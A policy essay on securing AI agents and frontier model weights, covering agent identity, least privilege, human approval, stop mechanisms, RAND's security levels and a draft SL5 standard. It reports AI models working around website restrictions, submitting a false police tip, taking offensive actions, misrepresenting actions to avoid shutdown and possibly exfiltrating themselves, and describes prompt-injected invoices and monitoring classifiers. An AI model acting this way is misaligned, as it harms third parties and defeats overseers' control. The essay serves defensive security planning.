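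| ITU recommendation | Work registered June 2026, due in late 2028 | None yet |

### The recurring controls and their limits

The six agencies want every agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and to be listed in a register of approved agents. Systems would refuse any agent or key not in the register. The insurer could then shut out the invoice agent without affecting the email assistant, and see which of them had changed a record. But an identity only shows which agent acted, and in the purchasing example every fraudulent payment carried the right name.

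An agent's credentials should expire when the job is finished, and the agent should need a new one for each high-impact action. If a thief copies an invoice-processing agent's key from a badly protected file, the key may be useless ten minutes later. Expiry does much less against an invoice written to manipulate the agent, because the agent processes it while its credential is still valid.

Least privilege works against both thieves and malicious invoices, provided that software checks permissions at every request. The agencies describe a customer support agent that relied on earlier permission checks. An attacker who had taken over its scheduling tool was able to reach account functions and then the agents that handled billing and refunds. The payment card council adds that independent controls, such as identity rules and network isolation, should enforce the restrictions. An instruction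 in the system prompt to "pay only registered garages" would not count as an independent control.

An agent that pays invoices needs permission to pay, so least privilege can only limit the loss. If the payment service accepts at most €5,000 per payment and the attacker gets ten payments through, the insurer loses up to €50,000. A daily limit for each garage would reduce that loss but would also delay payment of a busy garage's legitimate bills.

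Isolation keeps a fault in one agent from spreading. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and isolating agents so that they cannot write to their own logs. In their example, a malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both actions, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs, along with the evidence they contain. They recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

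Even complete logs can be hard to use. An agent may produce pages of reasoning for a single payment, much of it repetitive, and its tools may do things that the monitoring system does not detect. The insurer would benefit from keeping a short, separate record of each tool call that an employee or a simple program can search, with the time, payee, amount and the invoice that led to the call.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent. The agencies recommend monitoring agents live, with the ability to interrupt a task, and configuring them to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. They also warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down. A stop button should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. The insurer could have the payment service cancel the agent's credentials, which works whatever the agent does.

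The payment card council wants organisations that let agents work without individual approvals to define shutdown triggers and ways to reverse changes. Stopping an agent doesn't bring back money that has left the bank, so the simplest way to allow reversal for the invoice agent is to hold every payment for a few hours before release. An assessor could test this by starting 100 dummy payments, ordering a stop after the tenth and counting how many more go out.

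### Approval when requests are many

The joint guidance and the payment card council's guidance both include human approval, which is probably the control that managers find most reassuring. It is also the control that depends most on how many actions people have to review. The council warns that reviewers can trust AI output too much and overlook mistakes, and the agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Neither gives a measured error rate, so there is little evidence of how well approval works, even though the guidance relies on it heavily.

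Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 invoices a day, two of them fraudulent. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take nearly 17 hours, more than two people can work in a normal day. Each reviewer would see about a thousand good invoices for every bad one, and may well start to click "approve" without reading.

It would be better to ask less often. Ordinary code could approve small payments to established garages when the amount matches the estimate, and send the rest to a person. If that leaves 60 invoices a day, a reviewer can spend three minutes on each and finish in three hours. A fraudster who learns the rule will keep each invoice just below the limit, so the code should also add up the payments to each garage.

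The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has been misled may also give the reviewer a wrong summary, so the approval screen for a payment should show the payee and amount as the payment service received them, next to the original invoice.

Asking a second agent to approve the payment is cheaper, but if both agents use the same model, the same hidden sentence may fool them both. The second agent adds more protection if it uses a different model or, better, sees only the figures extracted from the invoice.

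The insurer can measure how often its reviewers miss false invoices by planting some and blocking the payments at a later step. Without such a test, a company doesn't know how well its approval step works. If reviewers approve ten of 50 planted in a month, the estimated miss rate is 20%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed events that tested these controls. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, describes agents that meddled with government sites during testing. The disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure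 their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic called the impact minimal in its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

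The next table considers how each control might have affected a case like the false tip.

| Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Own identity, short-lived credentials | Almost none, because a public form usually needs no login |
| Filter for injected instructions | None, if there was no hostile text to find |
| No access to the live internet | Prevents it |
| Permission to read websites but not to send data | Prevents most cases, though some forms send their answers inside a web address |
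| Approval before submitting any form | Prevents it if the reviewer reads the form, but slows down large tests |
| Logs that somebody reads promptly | Shortens the delay from months to perhaps a day |
| A way to stop the agent | Helps only after somebody has noticed |

The first two controls mainly address an outsider who steals a key or plants an instruction. Isolation, limits on sending data and prompt monitoring work whether the harmful behaviour originates with an outsider or with the model. An organisation with a limited budget should start with these three.

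Anthropic isolated its internal evaluations by cutting live web access. This is the surest fix for the tests, but it doesn't cover the events in internal use. It also makes the tests less realistic, which matters because agents may behave differently during evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes.

Anthropic had already added a control after Claude's more serious break-ins that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so stopping the agent doesn't depend on someone reading a log. But it might not flag an agent that fills in a form on a website it is allowed to visit, because that involves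 no escape or unexpected access.

In September Anthropic assessed the earlier incidents and found that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence of what they had done. The models may have believed everything was a simulation, but Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, even as it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The October report doesn't refute this, since a false tip is much milder than a break-in, but it shows that agents can also overstep in everyday work.

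For the insurer, the nearest equivalent is an invoice agent that looks for another way to complete a blocked payment, perhaps by splitting it into two smaller ones. No attacker is involved, and every credential is valid. A daily limit at the payment service would stop the agent, and an alert on blocked payments would notify an employee of the attempt.

### Standards and deployment

Agencies have produced guidance fairly quickly. Singapore took eight months to go from a draft to a final addendum. Formal standards take longer. EN 304 223 took 19 months from the UK's draft code to adoption, and ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. ITU-T registered its work on agents in June 2026 with medium priority and a target of the last quarter of 2028.

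Developers change their products and safeguards much faster than standards develop. Anthropic introduced its classifier and then cut off web access within about six weeks, so an auditor's August description of its test environment would have been out of date by mid-October. The agencies acknowledge this gap and advise organisations to assume, until standards mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly. They recommend starting with small, well-defined tasks and expanding an agent's access only as experience justifies it.

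The slower bodies can partly make up for their delay by writing rules that don't depend on how agents currently work. The ITU's plan names OpenClaw as a typical system and lists components of current agents, such as "skills", scheduled tasks and memory that changes as the agent learns. Some of these may have disappeared or changed greatly by 2028. A requirement that no agent can pay an account it has added itself would still make sense then, and the insurer could adopt it now.

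## Baseline standards and the theft of frontier models by states

The only provision on model weights in EN 304 223 requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential (5.2.1-4.2). It applies equally to an insurer that has fine-tuned a small model on synthetic insurance claims and to the maker of a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world. A foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal the frontier model but would not bother with the insurer's. ETSI does not name any class of attacker anywhere in the standard.

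*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), starts from the attacker instead. It cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the copy.

It is hard to know how often states try to steal frontier models. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two. But many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never learned of the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about, so the short list of known cases is not very reassuring.

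### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each. Its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, logs, multifactor login |
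| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Defences against routes that probably only states can use |
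| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Much stricter isolation, which may take about five years to develop |

To decide what each level needs, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier companies and government specialists. It listed 38 ways to reach the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, picking up a computer's stray radio signals and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The list also includes copying a model through queries, which protecting the weights file does not prevent.

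The experts scored how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest security level where the route it blocks scored above 1 for that level's attacker. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states.

The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the evidence for the top two levels is weaker. RAND warns it may have underestimated the threat, since capable states probably have methods that nobody else knows about. It also says its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

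### From a scale to a draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has been writing a standard for the top level since March 2025. Its engineers work with security staff from frontier companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

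The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the American catalogue that NIST is also adapting for AI. Control AC-3(2), for example, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, but lets each organisation specify which ones. The draft suggests operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and requires at least one of the two people to hold the highest clearance. An engineer can implement this, but would have to guess what "proportionate protections" means.

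If the insurer's model company decided that its next model needed this protection, it would start by reducing the number of copies of the weights. In 2024, RAND recommended that developers do this urgently by keeping all weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. The SL5 draft goes further and confines the weights to "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of an internal network that has no outside connection. Each enclave is in one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed, so a researcher could not open a terminal there to try something out.

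The weights also need protection while the model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer helps. In confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside itself, so an intruder who controls the surrounding computer still cannot read them. The chip must first prove its identity and that it is running approved software. Current products do not fully provide this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. ETSI's specification for computing platforms recommends but does not require tying decryption to a particular chip.

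Under the draft, the company would then vet its staff in five tiers, with interviews of employees and their references for the upper ones. Only people in the top tier could enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. This would stop one disgruntled engineer from walking out with a disk. It is less certain to stop an agent whom a foreign intelligence service has trained for years, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough.

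The building follows American rules for rooms that hold classified information. It has interlocking doors, shielding against radio leaks, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff could not bring in phones or make video calls. Data exchanged between protected sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device would not expose the data.

### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

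Since any of these defences might fail without anyone noticing, the draft adds a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit works because weights are far bigger than most of what a company needs to send out.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief would need at least 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to send it all. The next table compares that time with the amount of useful text the same connection could carry, assuming four bytes per token and 50 tokens a second for each user.

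| Outgoing limit | Time to send the weights | Users it can serve at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | About 2.5 years | About 60 |
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days | About 6,000 |
| 1.6 gigabits per second | About 83 minutes | About 1 million |

The slowest limit would be good protection for a model that a small research team uses internally, because the model would probably be obsolete by the time a thief had the whole file. A popular public chatbot needs a limit like the one in the last row, which hardly protects the weights at all. This is one reason to take seriously RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

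An intruder who can run code inside the enclave might also shorten these times by compressing the weights to four bits each, which would halve every figure in the middle column. But the thief has to share the connection with legitimate traffic. If staff normally use 90% of it, a thief who stays within the limit has only a tenth left, so the theft would take ten times as long. The company can help by sending out less data, for example by removing a model's private reasoning from each answer.

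The limit causes the most trouble for training across several sites. The sites must repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model, and at 10 megabits per second each exchange could take nine days. Under the draft, anything too big for the connection has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, exchanging updates by disk once a day, and accept that distributed training may prove infeasible. The disks are also a new target for theft, since one could hold the whole model.

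Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Limits on data transfer do little to protect these insights, which can fit on a page or be revealed by an employee in conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance about every eight months. A thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use an insight, whereas stolen weights can be used almost at once.

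### Where the developers stand

Frontier developers publish little detail about how they protect their weights, partly because a precise account would help attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, which included limits on outgoing data. It aimed them mainly at non-state attackers and left sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company out of scope. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised that year, uses RAND's levels to describe the security it recommends for dangerous capabilities.

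Outsiders put the leading companies in the middle of RAND's scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* places them at roughly SL3, which is not enough to stop a state. These are informed guesses, and nobody has published an independent assessment of a frontier developer against all of RAND's measures.

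The same article describes two security lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. In April 2026 a group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Neither case appears to have involved copying weights. The first is closer to a theft of insights and the second to unauthorised use, but a state could also exploit the weaknesses that led to both.

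Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had since postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which an outsider can't easily rule out.

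Even if the delay is costly, it allows only limited security improvements. In six weeks a company can delete spare copies, remove people's access and tighten its interfaces, but it cannot redesign a chip or build a shielded data centre.

### What the EU code asks

Unlike EN 304 223, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires each signatory to specify which attackers it aims to defend against. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, this security goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. Signatories must also consider their models' current and likely future capabilities when setting the goal.

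Under the chapter's corresponding measures, signatories keep a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, restrict the interfaces to them, guard against insiders and bring in outside reviewers. Most of these measures resemble those in RAND's SL2 and SL3. The code requires a company that expects attacks from states to plan for them, but it does not prescribe SL5, and a company could argue that it expects attacks only from criminals.

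The code may become stricter even if its wording doesn't change. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the code's commitment to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which means one that goes beyond best practice. If one developer shows that a limit on outgoing data works, the Commission could reasonably ask the others why they don't have one.

### When models find the flaws

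RAND's classes measure attackers in people, time and money, and AI models are changing how much an attacker can do with each. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A version of GPT 5.5 broke through a complex practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people and concluded that agents make cyberattacks feasible for novices. They also call for more realistic tests with active defenders, because simpler tests are now too easy for agents.

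RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. A theft that needed three flaws at that price would cost $1.5 million, which exceeds an SL3 attacker's maximum budget for one operation. If an AI model cut the cost of each flaw by 90%, the three would cost $150,000, and the same attacker could afford six attempts. A developer that met RAND's SL3 benchmark in 2024 and has changed nothing since may therefore no longer have SL3 protection.

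Easier access to software flaws matters less to the most capable states for any single operation, because they already have stocks of flaws and teams to use them, but it may let them attack more companies at once. It does not help them recruit spies or physically break into buildings.

Defenders can use the same models, and a frontier developer usually has the best one first. The developer can search its own code for vulnerabilities before an outsider does, but it has to fix every important one, while an attacker needs only one way in. This strengthens the case for enclaves that run very little software, because there is less code to search, and for hardware limits, which still hold after an intruder has taken over the computers behind them.

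Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in summer 2026, planning for this is no longer far-fetched. A limit on outgoing data slows a model as much as a person, but the draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at this threat.

### Is the baseline too modest?

There is a good case for keeping the European Standard modest. A baseline has to work for a firm of ten people, which would gain nothing from defences against states, such as a windowless building. If ETSI had required such defences, most organisations would have ignored the standard, including its useful provisions on permissions and suppliers. Model weights also differ in value far more than passwords do, so a single rule for all of them would be either too weak for a frontier developer or absurdly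 strict for an insurer.

But a modest standard can still specify its limits. A frontier developer could encrypt its weights, let 300 employees reach them from internet-connected offices, record that it considers this proportionate and claim conformity with EN 304 223. A minister or a large customer might then believe that meeting a European Standard protects the weights from theft. No frontier developer appears to have used the standard in this way, so this danger is still hypothetical. It would become real if governments started to accept conformity as proof of security in general.

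ETSI could remove most of the danger by adding a requirement that developers *shall* record which class of attacker their protections for confidential weights should stop, and why that is enough. A small firm could write "amateurs and a departing employee" and finish in an hour. A frontier developer would have to say whether it can stop a state. An insurer that uses a supplier's model would also find the answer useful, because someone with a stolen copy of that model can practise prompt injections in private, without leaving a trace in any log.

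### Who should write the stricter standard

The record alone would not make model weights safer, and companies have limited reasons to pay for SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. If a foreign army steals a company's model, the company suffers a commercial loss, but other people suffer the harm the army does with it.

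Companies also need government help with some protections. They have no counterintelligence service to warn them that a job applicant works for another state, and the strongest American encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national programme to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that the NSA help developers detect threats, and that agencies run a small pilot to find out whether advanced protection is feasible and what it costs. The pilot would be a sensible place to start, because the debate about SL5 includes very few measured costs.

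So far the US government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Auditors would need precise requirements to check against, which a high-security standard could provide.

They could test parts of it quite directly. For the outgoing limit:

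1. The inspectors put a terabyte of random numbers in an enclave, in place of a model.
2. They give a team of attackers full control of the computers inside and a week to get the file out.
3. They measure what leaves. With a limit of 100 kilobits per second, the team should get no more than about 7.6 gigabytes, which is less than 1% of the file.

The result would not depend on the inspectors' skill at finding software flaws. Vetting is much harder to verify, because an inspector can confirm that the interviews took place but not that everyone who passed them is loyal.

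A state that inspects a developer's defences also learns how to get past them. RAND assumes the thief is a foreign state, and warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A European government that rents an American model may be less reassured by an NSA inspection than the US government is. Inspectors could reduce the risk by testing with dummy files and never holding the keys, though they would still see how the system is laid out.

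ETSI is probably the wrong place to write such a standard, because some of its members come from countries whose agencies SL5 should keep out. National cyber agencies are better suited and could publish the requirements while keeping the details of each site secret. EN 304 223 could then refer frontier developers to the stricter text.

### Would SL5 slow research?

Developers object mainly that such security would slow their work. Researchers like to change a few lines of code and see what happens, but inside an enclave they would have to wait for testing and a signature. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels to reshape how organisations work, particularly if they protect insights as well as weights, because that could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that companies' security teams want better protection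 but are trying not to slow development.

Thiergart and colleagues reply that the strictest rules need to cover only work that touches the weights directly. Researchers could still write and test code elsewhere on the internal network, where models could also run experiments in confined environments. They also expect frontier companies to get more of their value from internal automated research and less from serving the public. If they are right, the commercial cost of isolation will fall as model theft becomes more dangerous.

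Suppose SL5 slowed a company's research by 10%, or about five weeks a year. IAPS puts China's AI developers seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a theft might erase the company's lead of about 30 weeks. By this rough calculation, which considers only speed, SL5 would be worthwhile if it prevented a theft that had at least a one in six chance of happening that year. The threshold could be higher, since a thief with the weights might not know how to build the next model. It could also be much lower for a government, which has to count the harm to others.

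Nobody has measured the 10% slowdown, and a company could reasonably refuse to accept it for a model only slightly better than those anyone can download. The company has less excuse for putting off ordering suitable chips, choosing a site and setting up a vetting programme. These preparations would hardly interrupt today's research, and without them it could not switch to SL5 in six months when it had a model that needed it.
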